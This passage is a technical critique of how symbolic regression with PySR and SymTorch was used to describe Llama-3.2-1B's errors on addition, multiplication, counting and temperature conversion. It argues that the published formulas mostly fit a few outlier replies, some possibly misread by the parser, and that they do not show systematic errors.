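| 10 | $x_0 + x_1\,(0.98 + 1/(x_0 - 70.19))$ | 1,634 | 0.610 |
| 21 | (longer) | 1,131 | 0.017 |
| 22 | the published formula | 1,009 | 0.115 |
| 28 | (longer) | 713 | 0.095 |
| 30 | (longer) | 705 | 0.006 |

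The best constant has a loss of 152,241, and $x_0 + x_1$ reduces this to 8,858, a factor of 17.2. Its score is the logarithm of 17.2, which is 2.84, divided by the two units of complexity it adds. This gives 1.42, by far the highest score on the list. A score of 1.42 means the loss falls by a factor of about four per added unit. The published formula's loss is only 11% lower than that of the formula before it.

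A formula's score also depends on what else the search happened to find. In the first search, the formula at complexity 10 had a loss of 1,657 and a score of 1.57, the highest on that list. The second search found a slightly better formula at complexity 10, but it scored only 0.61 because the list also contained the formula at complexity 8, so the improvement was split between the two. PySR's choice of the published formula also depended on another entry. The formula before it on the list, at complexity 21, is barely better than the one at complexity 20. If PySR had not found that entry, the published formula's score would have been 0.066, and PySR would have picked the formula at complexity 28.

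### The 1.5 filter

Tan and colleagues say that the score determined which formulas they published, and the notebook also describes the best equation as the one that gains the most accuracy per increase in complexity. If they had used only that rule, the published formula for addition would be $x_0 + x_1$.

But PySR's default rule, called "best", first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss on the list, then chooses the formula with the highest score from the rest. In the second addition search, the lowest loss was 704.6, so the cut-off was about 1,057. Only six of the 20 formulas passed, and $x_0 + x_1$, with a loss of 8,858, was not one of them. The rule chose the formula at complexity 22, which had the highest score of the six.

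The same rule reproduces PySR's choice on all five lists in the notebook.

| Search | Complexity with highest score | Lowest loss | Cut-off | Complexity PySR chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, first | 10 (1.57) | 752 | 1,127 | 22 (0.09) |
| Addition, second | 3 (1.42) | 705 | 1,057 | 22 (0.11) |
| Multiplication | 10 (4.81) | 2.73 million | 4.09 million | 13 (0.36) |
| Counting | 29 (0.92) | 0.00045 | 0.00068 | 29 (0.92) |
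| Temperature | 8 (1.69) | 1,149 | 1,723 | 20 (0.14) |

The numbers in brackets are scores. Choosing by score alone would have led to the same formula only for counting, where the cut-off is so low that just one formula passes.

The filter removes a correct formula whenever a longer one reduces the loss by more than a third. Because the losses are mean squared errors, a reduction of a third corresponds to only an 18% reduction in the root-mean-square error. For addition, any longer formula with a loss below 5,905 eliminates $x_0 + x_1$. The formula at complexity 8 does so by adding a single reciprocal, which mainly serves to match one badly wrong answer.

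The same model answers can therefore lead to different formulas, depending on how long PySR allows formulas to become. If the second addition list is cut off at a chosen complexity, as if the search had stopped there, the default rule selects $x_0 + x_1$ for limits from 3 to 7. It selects the formula at complexity 8 for a limit of 8 or 9, the one at complexity 10 for limits from 10 to 21, and the published formula for limits of 22 or more.

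This weakens one of Tan and colleagues' inferences. The correct equation was on the Pareto front for every task except counting but was not chosen as best, and they take this to suggest that the model gets these tasks mostly right "with the addition of some systematic errors". The model does make errors, since $x_0 + x_1$ would otherwise have a loss of zero. But the rejection of that formula shows only that some longer one fits these 50 rows considerably better. The errors need not be systematic, because a long enough formula can also fit a few unrelated mistakes.

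Greedy decoding probably makes the problem worse, because it makes the model's outputs deterministic and so removes random noise from the table. With noisy measurements and many more rows than constants, longer formulas soon stop reducing the loss much, so a simple formula can stay within a factor of 1.5 of the lowest loss. With a small, noise-free table, the loss can keep falling towards zero as the formulas grow, and the cut-off falls with it.

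### Other ways to choose

PySR has two other built-in rules. The "score" rule skips the filter and would pick $x_0 + x_1$ from the second addition list. The "accuracy" rule takes the formula with the lowest loss, which on that list is the one at complexity 30. Investigators should ideally publish the whole front, but if they publish only one formula, they should at least say which rule they used to pick it.

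Other researchers choose a formula using data that was not used in the search. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025), which distils text and image classifiers into formulas, applies a one-standard-error rule to separate validation data. Such a rule selects the simplest formula whose score is within one standard error of the best. Soltani et al. (2026), in *Learning to Rank for Model Selection*, train a ranking model on many Pareto fronts to predict which entries will have the lowest error on held-out data. Liu and colleagues inspected the formulas and saw that those with one input already fitted well and that more inputs hardly helped, so they took the best one-input formula for each skill.

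A single loss value also doesn't show where a formula fails. In *From Score to Diagnosis*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare the formula with the data separately in small regions of the input range, and refit the constants on random resamples of the data. If a formula fits well but its predictions change a lot between resamples, they treat it as overfitted and simplify it. The formula $x_0 + x_1$ has no constants, so refitting can't change it. The published addition formula has four constants, and one of them, 70.16, determines where the formula divides by zero.

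### Squared error and outliers

PySR minimises squared error by default, which gives large mistakes a lot of influence. An answer wrong by 600 counts as much as 36 answers wrong by 100, whereas under absolute error it would count as much as six. PySR also offers the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, and it accepts custom loss functions.

Suppose a model answers 41 of 50 sums correctly, is off by 100 on eight and off by 600 on one. The formula $x_0 + x_1$ then has a mean squared error of 8,800 and a mean absolute error of 28. A longer formula that matches the one extreme answer and gives the same results as $x_0 + x_1$ on the other rows reduces these errors to 1,600 and 16. The absolute error improves much less, but still by a factor of 1.75, so PySR's filter would discard $x_0 + x_1$ under either loss. If the loss were the number of rows the formula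 gets wrong, it would fall only from nine to eight, and the filter would keep $x_0 + x_1$. However, this count usually stays the same when a constant changes slightly, so BFGS would have no slope to follow.

Losses that resist outliers give less weight to the language model's largest mistakes, which are among the few informative rows. Such a loss is a good choice for describing what the model usually does. To learn how the model fails, an investigator could instead subtract the correct answer from each output and study the differences.

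### What the operators can express

Tan and colleagues write that PySR makes no assumptions about the form of a function beyond the chosen operators and the complexity limit. For arithmetic on written numbers, the choice of operators is a strong assumption. Column addition requires taking the last digit of a number, carrying from one column to the next, and discarding a remainder. SymTorch's default set has no operator for any of these steps.

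All the default operators give smooth curves, except at poles, the input values where a formula divides by zero. The last digit of $x$ rises from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0. A sum of sine waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33 and so on can approximate this pattern, but each additional wave of the form $a \sin(bx)$ adds nine units of complexity, so a limit of 30 allows at most three. The Llama experiments ruled out even these, because they restricted the argument of sine and the exponential to a single variable or constant. This allows $\sin(x_0)$ but not $\sin(0.628x_0)$, so every wave has a period of $2\pi$, about 6.28, rather than 10. PySR's *Features and Options* recommends such constraints to get more interpretable equations.

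The operator set can also produce sharp spikes. The reciprocal allows a pole anywhere, and combining it with sine gives a function that behaves erratically on whole numbers. For example, $1/\sin(x)$ is about 1.2 at $x = 1$, −113 at $x = 22$ and −33,000 at $x = 355$. A search can use such terms to match individual rows whether or not the model computes anything similar.

An investigator can define new operators in PySR, and one addition would make a large difference. Let $r(x)$ be the remainder when $x$ is divided by 10. A model that always forgot to carry from the units column would return

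$$x_0 + x_1 - r(x_0) - r(x_1) + r(x_0 + x_1).$$

For 28 + 35, this gives 63 − 8 − 5 + 3 = 53. If subtraction is also available, the formula has a complexity of 14, well within PySR's limit. Without the remainder operator, no short formula describes the same behaviour exactly, and the search would return a formula with sines and poles that fits part of the table.

The investigator has to suspect column addition before adding the operator, and every extra operator enlarges the search. A search over short programs, which can loop through digits, can also express such procedures. In either case, a complicated formula may mean only that the search lacked the operations needed to express the model's procedure simply.

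### Local formulas with SLIME

SLIME, SymTorch's method for fitting a formula around a single input $x^{*}$, comes from earlier work by Fong and Motani. It uses the $J$ nearest points in the existing data and synthetic points drawn from a normal distribution around $x^{*}$. In SymTorch, the variance of that distribution is half the variance of the neighbours by default, so $J$ controls the size of the region. SLIME then looks for the formula $s$ that minimises

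$$\sum_{z_i \,\in\, \text{synthetic}} e^{-\lVert x^{*} - z_i \rVert^2 / \sigma^2} \bigl[f(z_i) - s(z_i)\bigr]^2 \; + \; M \sum_{z_j \,\in\, \text{neighbours}} \bigl[f(z_j) - s(z_j)\bigr]^2 .$$

The exponential factor gives synthetic points less weight the farther they are from $x^{*}$. A point at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as one at $x^{*}$, and a point at twice that distance counts 2%. The constant $M$ sets the weight of the real data points.

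Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME, which fits a linear formula, on eight tabular datasets. Six were for classification tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and two were for regression, predicting house prices and the strength of concrete. For each dataset they trained a small neural network as the black box, picked five inputs at random, and fitted both surrogates around each one. They then tested the surrogates on 500 new points from the same neighbourhood.

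SLIME did better on most measures. The regression tasks were scored with a weighted $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than predicting the local average. SLIME had the higher score at all ten inputs. In the classification tasks, its predicted probabilities at the chosen input were closer to the network's in 27 of 30 cases and equally close in two others.

However, LIME was often a weak baseline, with an $R^2$ that was negative at nine of the ten regression inputs and as low as −74. A linear formula with a free constant should rarely do much worse than the local average if it is fitted to points from the neighbourhood it is tested on. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, so it probably fitted a much wider region than the one they tested. If so, the comparison partly reflects the choice of neighbourhood, not only the advantage of non-linear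 formulas. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* also criticises LIME's assumption of linearity, but proposes a surrogate made of several linear pieces.

SLIME's own fit was poor in several cases. Its $R^2$ was negative at four of the ten regression inputs and above 0.7 at only two. For one person in the Adult dataset, which has 108 input columns, the formula almost matched the network at the chosen input. But its cross-entropy over the neighbourhood, which measures error in predicted probabilities, was 15.94, compared with 1.17 for LIME. The formula is a reciprocal, so it may have a pole nearby. At one input in the German Credit dataset, the formula's probabilities matched the network's almost exactly, but the two predicted the same class for only 5% of the surrounding points. Tan and colleagues' summary chart for classification shows only the agreement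 at the chosen input, where both formulas do well.

None of the eight black boxes was a language model, and the way SLIME defines a neighbourhood may not suit arithmetic on written numbers. It treats 299 as close to 300, even though every digit differs and adding 1 to 299 produces two carries, and it treats 400 as far from 300, even though only one digit differs. If a model's mistakes depend on digits and carries, the sums most similar to a given sum may be a hundred or more away, where SLIME gives them almost no weight.

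## What the formulas say about addition, multiplication and temperature conversion

Tan and colleagues interpret their formulas for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as descriptions of the model's systematic errors, and write that the method reveals "how, and where, the model's internal heuristics deviate from the intended operations". The losses printed in SymTorch's notebook support a narrower interpretation. In all three tasks, most of the difference between the published formula and the correct one comes from fitting a few individual replies, some of which the parser may have misread.

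### The published formulas

Each task had 50 inputs, and the addition and multiplication tasks used the same pairs of numbers. Each search took 5 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

| Task | Correct formula | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $x_0 + x_1$ | $x_0 + x_1\left(\frac{1}{x_0 - 70.16} + 1.07 - 0.00013\left(x_1 + \frac{1}{\sin x_1 + 0.80}\right)\right)$ |
| Multiplication | $x_0 x_1$ | $x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3 \sin x_0}\right)$ |
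| Celsius to Fahrenheit | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ | $x\left(1.68 + \frac{1}{x - 168.86} + \frac{1}{x - 129.65} + \frac{1}{x - 51.87}\right) + 32.11$ |

The temperature formula here comes from the notebook. The paper's version seems to have lost its brackets, because it ends in 33.79, which is 1.68 + 32.11. It converts 30 °C to about 32 °F, while the notebook's version gives 81 °F. The correct value is 86 °F.

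Tan and colleagues report no held-out test for any of these formulas. PySR computed every loss on the same 50 rows it used for the search. They test on new data elsewhere, for example when comparing SLIME with LIME, and doing so here would have taken only another 50 prompts. Without such a test, a low loss could mean that a formula captures a pattern in the model's answers or that it merely reproduces some of them.

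The losses help to separate these cases. Tan and colleagues do not make the following calculations, which use the notebook's printed losses and unrounded constants. Each loss is a mean squared error over 50 rows, so multiplying it by 50 gives the total squared error. If a new term corrects one row and barely affects the other 49, the total falls by the square of that row's error, and the square root of the drop gives the size of the error.

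### Addition: one reply about 600 too low

The formula $x_0 + x_1$ has a loss of 8,858, so its total squared error is 442,900. In the first of the notebook's two addition searches, PySR found an extra term, $1/(0.854 - 0.0124x_0)$, that cuts the total to 82,828. The drop of 360,072 is almost exactly 600 squared, so one reply that was 600 too low would explain it.

The term also shows which row this was, since its pole is at 68.87 and it subtracts about 600 at $x_0 = 69$. During the search, PySR printed three versions of the term with quite different constants. The table shows how much each version adds to the sum.

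| Added term | At $x_0 = 68$ | At $x_0 = 69$ | At $x_0 = 70$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(0.34498 - 0.005024x_0)$ | +299 | −597 | −149 | 1,660 |
| $1/(0.49053 - 0.0071333x_0)$ | +183 | −600 | −114 | 1,657 |
| $1/(0.85401 - 0.0124012x_0)$ | +93 | −598 | −71 | 1,657 |

The versions fit the data equally well, even though they agree at 69 and differ by up to 200 at 68. So the 50 pairs almost certainly included one starting with 69 and none starting with 68 or 70.

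The second search, which produced the published formula, found formulas that multiply the pole term by $x_1$, so they can be used to estimate the other number in the sum. The formula at complexity 10 subtracts 600 from the sum at $x_0 = 69$ only if $x_1$ is about 693. Longer formulas on the same list give an $x_1$ between roughly 680 and 700. The question was therefore probably 69 plus a number near 690. The right answer would be about 760, but the wrapper recorded about 160.

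The model may have dropped the leading 6 from a number like 693, which would make its answer exactly 600 too low. The parser may instead have picked up an intermediate sum from the written working. These are only guesses, since the notebook doesn't print the reply. Nobody could infer either explanation from the published formula, in which the mistake appears as $x_1$ divided by $x_0 - 70.16$.

The sine term probably serves the same purpose for a different reply. It contains $1/(\sin x_1 + 0.80)$, which is large only when $\sin x_1$ is very close to −0.80. The whole numbers from 0 to 998 whose sines come closest are 175, 180, 885 and 890. The term adds about 24 to the answer at the two smaller numbers, 126 at 885 and 115 at 890. For most other numbers it changes the answer by less than 1.

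The formula at complexity 14 on the same list has the same form as the published one, but without the sine term. Adding the sine term lowers the total squared error by 18,519, or about 136 squared. The simpler formula is about 30 too low when the second number is 885 or 890, so a single reply there that was 100 too high would roughly account for the reduction.

That leaves a gentle curve, $x_1(0.07 - 0.00013x_1)$, which lowers the answer by up to 58 when the second number is large. This curve is the best candidate for a systematic error, but a few large mistakes among many correct answers could also produce it, in which case it would not describe any individual reply. Leaving out the reply that was 600 too low, the squared errors of $x_0 + x_1$ add up to about 82,900, roughly the total that eight errors of 100 would give. In the notebook's demonstration, the model answered 1445 to 972 + 373,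 which is exactly 100 too high. Other combinations of mistakes would also fit the total.

The published formula gives sensible answers far from its pole, such as 805 for 300 + 500, but near the pole it gives 143 for 69 + 500, −2,460 for 70 + 500 and 1,173 for 71 + 500. The data contain no evidence that the model would answer −2,460.

### Multiplication: two formulas for one bad product

A single row has even more influence on the multiplication results. The correct formula, $x_0x_1$, has a loss of 16.8 billion. At complexity 10, PySR found a formula with one extra term that removes 99.5% of it:

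$$x_0\left(x_1 + \frac{x_0}{x_1 - 982.95}\right).$$

At complexity 11, it found a different one that removes 99.95%:

$$x_0\left(x_1 + \frac{1}{\sin x_0 - 0.0540}\right).$$

One formula has a pole that depends on the second number, and the other has poles that depend on the first. They have nothing in common as descriptions of how a model multiplies, but both identify the same row.

The complexity 10 formula can cancel a large product only when $x_1 = 982$, just below the formula's pole, and $x_0$ is around 935. The complexity 11 formula requires the sine of $x_0$ to be just under 0.0540, and the sine of 933 is 0.0530. The bad row is therefore almost certainly 933 × 982, whose correct answer is 916,206. The table compares the formulas on this product and two neighbouring ones.

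| Product | Correct answer | Formula at complexity 10 | Formula at complexity 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 933 × 982 | 916,206 | about 3,300 | about 1,000 |
| 932 × 982 | 915,224 | about 4,200 | about 916,400 |
| 933 × 981 | 915,273 | about 469,700 | about 90 |

Both formulas give a tiny answer for 933 × 982, but they can differ from each other by hundreds of thousands when either number changes by 1. The published formula, at complexity 13, is a variant of the one at complexity 11 and also gives a little over 1,000 for the bad row.

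The losses give a better estimate of what the wrapper recorded. The total squared error is 837.95 billion for $x_0x_1$ and 0.19 billion for the published formula, with nearly all of the latter from other rows. The error of $x_0x_1$ on the bad row was therefore about 915,290, so the recorded value was about 915 to 920.

The worst error in the multiplication data may be a correct answer that the parser cut short. A thousandth of the correct answer is about 916, and the parser's equals-sign pattern stops at a decimal point or a space. If the model wrote "= 916.206" or "= 916 206", the wrapper would have stored 916. The notebook doesn't print the reply, so a reader can't confirm this, but the match is close enough that anyone repeating the experiment should check that reply first.

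The same row distorts simpler formulas on the list. At complexity 5, PySR found $0.853x_0x_1$. The row's recorded value, near 916, is enough to pull the coefficient down from 1 to 0.853 and to explain the accompanying fall in the loss, so the formula doesn't show that the model underestimates products by 15%.

The other 49 products were much more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of about 2,000 compared with an average recorded answer of about 230,000. The numbers 933 and 982 were not unusually hard for the model, because the addition data also included 933 + 982, and the losses show that its error on that sum was at most about 290.

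The published formula repeats the failure in places where no data support it. Its poles lie where $\sin x_0$ is about 0.053, and besides 933, three other whole numbers below 999 are very close to a pole: 132, 223 and 842. For 223 × 500 the formula gives about −57,700, but the correct answer is 111,500. The numbers 223 and 933 have almost the same sine because they differ by 710, which is very nearly a whole number of sine periods, and this is a property of $\pi$, not evidence about Llama.

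### Temperature: a missing division, or a misread one

The published temperature formula has three poles, and two of them clearly correspond to single inputs. The pole at 168.86 affects 169 °C, where the formula gives 1,544 °F instead of the correct 336.2 °F. The pole at 51.87 affects 52 °C, where the formula gives 510 °F instead of 125.6 °F.

Both values resemble a conversion without the division by five. Multiplying 169 by 9 gives 1,521, and adding 32 gives 1,553. For 52, the same steps give 468 and 500. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

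- The model forgot to divide. It would then have answered 1,553 and 500.
- The model wrote something like "= 1521/5 + 32" and the parser took the digits after the equals sign. The wrapper would then have recorded 1,521 and 468.

The values for the two explanations differ by only 32, and the fitted formulas are not precise enough to distinguish between them. At 169 °C, different formulas on the list give values from about 1,527 to 1,557. The higher values seem slightly more likely, but only checking the replies could settle which explanation is right.

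The remaining pole, at 129.65, is harder to interpret because it lies between two possible inputs. The formula gives about 50 °F at 129 °C and about 624 °F at 130 °C, but the correct answers are 264.2 °F and 266 °F. At least one of these temperatures was probably in the data with a wrong value, but the printed losses do not show which.

For temperature conversion, the Pareto front contained an equation with the correct linear form but the wrong coefficients, although Tan and colleagues state that the correct equation was on it. The linear formula in the notebook is $2.08x + 19.07$, while the correct one is $1.8x + 32$. A longer search on the same data would not have changed this. Both formulas have a complexity of 5, so only the better-fitting one stays on the front, and outliers pull the best fit away from the correct formula. Most of this shift comes from the value at 169 °C. If the wrapper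 recorded 1,553 there, that row adds 1.48 million to the correct formula's total squared error. The best-fitting line has a total squared error of 1.76 million across all 50 rows.

The losses printed in the notebook almost certainly belong to the published formulas, because the published constants match the notebook's after rounding. The notebook and the paper could still describe different runs, since the notebook runs each search for 1,000 iterations and the paper's appendix gives 5,000.

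### What the search recovered

Tan and colleagues are right that the model mostly performs the intended operations. PySR received only the operators and 50 rows per task, and found $x_0 + x_1$ and $x_0x_1$ at complexity 3. The sum formula's squared error is 94% lower than that of the best constant. The product formula's is only 63% lower, but nearly all of the remaining error comes from 933 × 982. Even the temperature formula contains a constant of 32.11, close to the 32 in the correct conversion, although the best straight line had no constant that close. The formula's poles fit the outliers, so its other constants could move towards the values that suit most of the rows.

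The formulas also show where some of the errors are. A reader who knows what a pole does can work back to 69, 933 × 982 and 169 °C, as the calculations above do. Subtracting the correct answers from the outputs would show the same rows more directly.

The word "systematic" has much less support. It implies that the model would make similar mistakes on similar inputs, but most of the improvement in fit comes from single rows. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small changes to the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even under deterministic decoding. The notebook's greedy decoding makes each failure repeatable, but the model may still answer similar inputs correctly.

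### Why a pole fits an isolated failure so cheaply

The inputs are all whole numbers, so a pole can lie between two of them without causing a division by zero in the data. The term $1/(x_0 - 69.00167)$ equals about −600 at 69, −1 at 68 and 1 at 70. By moving the constant slightly, PySR can produce almost any value at 69 while hardly changing the other rows. The term adds only 5 to the complexity of $x_0 + x_1$.

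The second addition search found this form at complexity 8, but with a poorly tuned constant, 69.00627, which subtracts only about 160 at 69 and gives a loss of 5,540. A constant of 69.00167 would have given a loss of about 1,660, close to what the search reached at complexity 10.

A low-degree polynomial could match a value 600 below its neighbours only by bending over a wide range, which would make it fit many other rows worse. Without the reciprocal operator, PySR would have had far fewer ways to fit the outliers with little added complexity, and the simple formulas would have looked better by comparison. Because of PySR's 1.5 filter, the published result contains these reciprocal corrections.

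A pole in the formula also doesn't show what caused the error. An answer exactly 600 too low suggests a problem with a hundreds digit, and a temperature of 1,553 suggests a missing division. A reciprocal can reproduce either number equally well, whatever the cause.

### Systematic errors in other models' arithmetic

Language models make systematic arithmetic errors, but the ones researchers have found depend on the digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right. Llama-3.2-3B, a larger relative of the model Tan and colleagues used, got 25.0%.

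Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually close, with an average error of 1.1% of the correct answer. A recorded value of 916 for 933 × 982 is off by 99.9%. This is another reason to suspect the parser, although the two experiments used different models and prompts.

Bolton and colleagues also found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine other digits have the same parity. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large across 3,542 wrong tens digits. The effect was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B.

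This error is systematic, but the search on Llama's products could not have found one like it. A wrong tens digit with the right parity changes the answer by 20, 40, 60 or 80, which adds very little to the squared error compared with an error of 915,000. SymTorch's default operators also include nothing that extracts a digit. Bolton and colleagues found the pattern by comparing the answers with the correct ones column by column.

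Larger models also make errors that depend on columns. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, which had to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Accuracy fell substantially with length for every system except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. At 20 digits, most systems already made a noticeable number of mistakes.

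Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted by a few digits. The other is a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Llama's answer to 972 + 373 has an extra 1 in the hundreds column, but it does not count as a close carry error because the tens column adds up to 14.

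Misalignment depends partly on how the software splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, and the model was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors, by contrast, largely fit a model in which each close carry fails independently with the same probability $p$, so a sum with $n$ close carries avoids such errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 2%, a sum with one close carry would avoid them 98% of the time, and a sum with 20 would avoid them 67% of the time.

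A rule based on the number of close carries predicts which sums are risky, but not which of those will fail. A formula for the probability of an error could be short, while a formula fitted to individual answers would have to reproduce each failure separately. To find the short formula, an investigator would have to change both the input and the output of the search, fitting the error rate as a function of the number of close carries.

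Frontier models in 2026 handle sums and products of the size in the Llama experiment far better than that one-billion-parameter model from 2024 did. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked models to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any reasoning. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right.

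## What the formulas say about counting

SymTorch concludes in its notebook, from the counting task, that the model "is really terrible at counting". The recorded answers were mostly wrong. But the formula fitted to them is weak evidence about how the model counts, because the task has only 16 possible inputs.

### Six digits in the paper, four in the notebook

Tan and colleagues describe the task as counting the 1s in a six-digit string of 0s and 1s, so the expected formula is $x_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_5$. Apart from the order of its terms, this is the formula they published instead:

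$$(1.67 - 0.11x_0)\bigl(x_1 + x_2 + (x_1(x_0 + 1.43) - 2.50)(x_0 + x_3 - 2.15)(x_2 - 0.53)\bigr)$$

It contains neither $x_4$ nor $x_5$, and a reader might infer that the model ignores the last two digits. The notebook suggests a duller explanation. Its code draws 25 strings of four digits, and its search ended with

$$x_2 + (1.667 - 0.105x_0)\bigl(x_1 + 0.921 + (x_1(x_0 + 1.434) - 2.501)(x_2 - 0.521)(x_0 + x_3 - 1.232)\bigr).$$

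Most of the constants match, so both formulas almost certainly come from the same four-digit run. The paper's version seems to be missing some brackets, as its temperature formula is. 2.15 is the sum of 1.232 and 0.921, and the $x_2$ that stands alone in the notebook's version is inside the multiplication in the paper's. For the string 1000, the paper's version gives −2.4 and the notebook's gives 0.97. The calculations below use the notebook's version.

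### Recovering the replies

The notebook doesn't print the model's answers, but its list of formulas is enough to reconstruct them, assuming every answer was a whole number. The best constant is 2.92, which must be the mean of the 25 answers, so they add up to 73. The constant in the next formula, $x_2 + 2.44$, is the mean of each answer minus $x_2$. Those differences add up to 61, so 12 of the strings had a 1 in third place. Several other short formulas give more totals in the same way.

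The remaining conditions come from the final formula. Its loss of 0.00045 means a total squared error of 0.011 over 25 rows, so its value on every row is within 0.11 of the recorded answer. For four of the 16 strings, its value is more than 0.11 from any whole number, so those four can't have been in the data. Only one set of answers and repeats satisfies all of the conditions.

| String | Number of 1s | Times drawn | Recorded answer | Formula |
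|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | none | −1.14 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 0010 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 0011 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 0100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.06 |
| 0101 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 0110 | 2 | 0 | none | 5.25 |
| 0111 | 3 | 0 | none | 4.40 |
| 1000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1001 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 1010 | 2 | 0 | none | 2.87 |
| 1011 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 1101 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.04 |
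| 1110 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.01 |
| 1111 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.96 |

Only 5 of the 25 answers were right, and 15 were one too high. The other five came from two strings. The wrapper recorded 5 for 0010, which has only four digits, and 1 for 1011. As with the worst arithmetic errors, the parser may have picked up the wrong number, so someone should read those replies before attributing the errors to the model.

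The data do show overcounting. The recorded answers for the 25 strings average 2.92, while the correct answers average exactly 2.00, the same as the average over all 16 strings. The model overcounted on seven of the 12 distinct strings and undercounted on one. It saw four strings with two 1s and answered 3 for all of them. In a separate demonstration in the notebook, the wrapper returned 4 for 000101, which also has two 1s. This is better evidence of a systematic error than anything in the addition or multiplication data, although it comes from a single prompt.

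The table also shows why the search never listed the correct formula. On these rows, $x_0 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ has a loss of 2.84, about twice the loss of the constant formula 2.92, so a much simpler formula fits better. The correlation between the correct counts and the recorded answers is only 0.04, but it rises to 0.87 without the five rows for 0010 and 1011.

A plainer description is that the model usually returns the correct count plus one. This matches 15 of the 25 answers exactly, but its squared error of 2.00 is also higher than the constant's, so it never appears on the list. The finding isn't secure either, because always answering 3 would match 13 of the 25.

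### Why a near-zero error means little here

A loss of 0.00045 looks like a triumph for the formula. However, any function of four binary digits has an exact formula made only of additions and multiplications. With two digits, for example, and $f_{10}$ standing for the answer to the string 10, the formula is

$$f(x_0, x_1) = f_{00} + (f_{10} - f_{00})\,x_0 + (f_{01} - f_{00})\,x_1 + (f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00})\,x_0 x_1 .$$

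Substituting any of the four strings into the formula gives the right entry, whatever the entries are. Strings of four digits need 16 coefficients instead of four, one for each possible product of digits. A model that answered at random would also have an exact formula of this kind, as long as it always gave the same answer to the same string.

The notebook's formula is a compressed version of such a polynomial. It has seven fitted constants and had to match 12 distinct strings, which is some compression, but the search could also choose how to combine the constants and variables. A plain list of the 12 answers is shorter than the formula, which has a complexity of 29.

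Much of the formula's precision is also unnecessary. The answers are whole numbers, so a formula only has to come within 0.5 of them. The entry at complexity 25 has a total squared error of 0.08, so it misses no answer by more than 0.29 and reproduces all 25 answers after rounding. The four extra units of complexity only reduce errors that rounding would remove, but PySR's 1.5 filter rejected the simpler formula.

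A rule about counting should make predictions for strings outside the data. For the four missing strings, the formula predicts −1.14, 5.25, 4.40 and 2.87. The last is plausible, because it rounds to 3, like the answers to the other strings with two 1s. It would be very surprising if the model answered −1 for 0000. Four more queries would show whether the predictions are right, but they would also complete the table, leaving no four-digit strings for a formula to predict.

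Longer strings would give a more serious test. There are 256 strings of eight digits, so an investigator could fit a formula to half of them and check it on the rest. Treating the eight digits as separate variables would make the search for a formula much harder. Using only the number of 1s and the length of the string would make it easier, but this assumes that the positions of the 1s don't matter, and the answers 5, 2, 1 and 1 for the four strings with a single 1 suggest that they do.

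### The formula's variables and the model's tokens

The formula treats the four digits as separate variables, but the model receives them as two tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, so 0010 becomes 001 and 0. To count the 1s, the model needs to have learned which digits the token 001 contains.

The network receives $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a single token, one of eight possible, and $x_3$ as a separate token. The factor $(x_0 + x_3 - 1.232)$ therefore adds one digit of the first token to the whole of the second, and nothing suggests that the model does this. The data also contain no string that starts with the token 011, so everything the formula implies about that token is extrapolation.

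Tokenization is a popular explanation for counting errors. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists it as a cause alongside the encoding of positions and the make-up of the training data. An experiment on the Llama task could test it by sending all 16 strings in several formats:

- 0010, as in the notebook
- 0 0 1 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, which give each digit its own token
- 0 010, which keeps a group of three but moves the boundary

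If the errors come from grouping, they should mostly disappear in the second format. In the last format they should change, because different digits now share a token. The investigator should print the tokens to confirm the splits and read the replies, because the model may write the digits out one by one before counting them.

Separators themselves affect how well models count, so it is worth trying more than one. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count repeated symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). Replacing the commas with spaces lowered the limit in all six open-weight models that they ran themselves. If Llama still miscounted 0 0 1 0, the spaces might be the cause.

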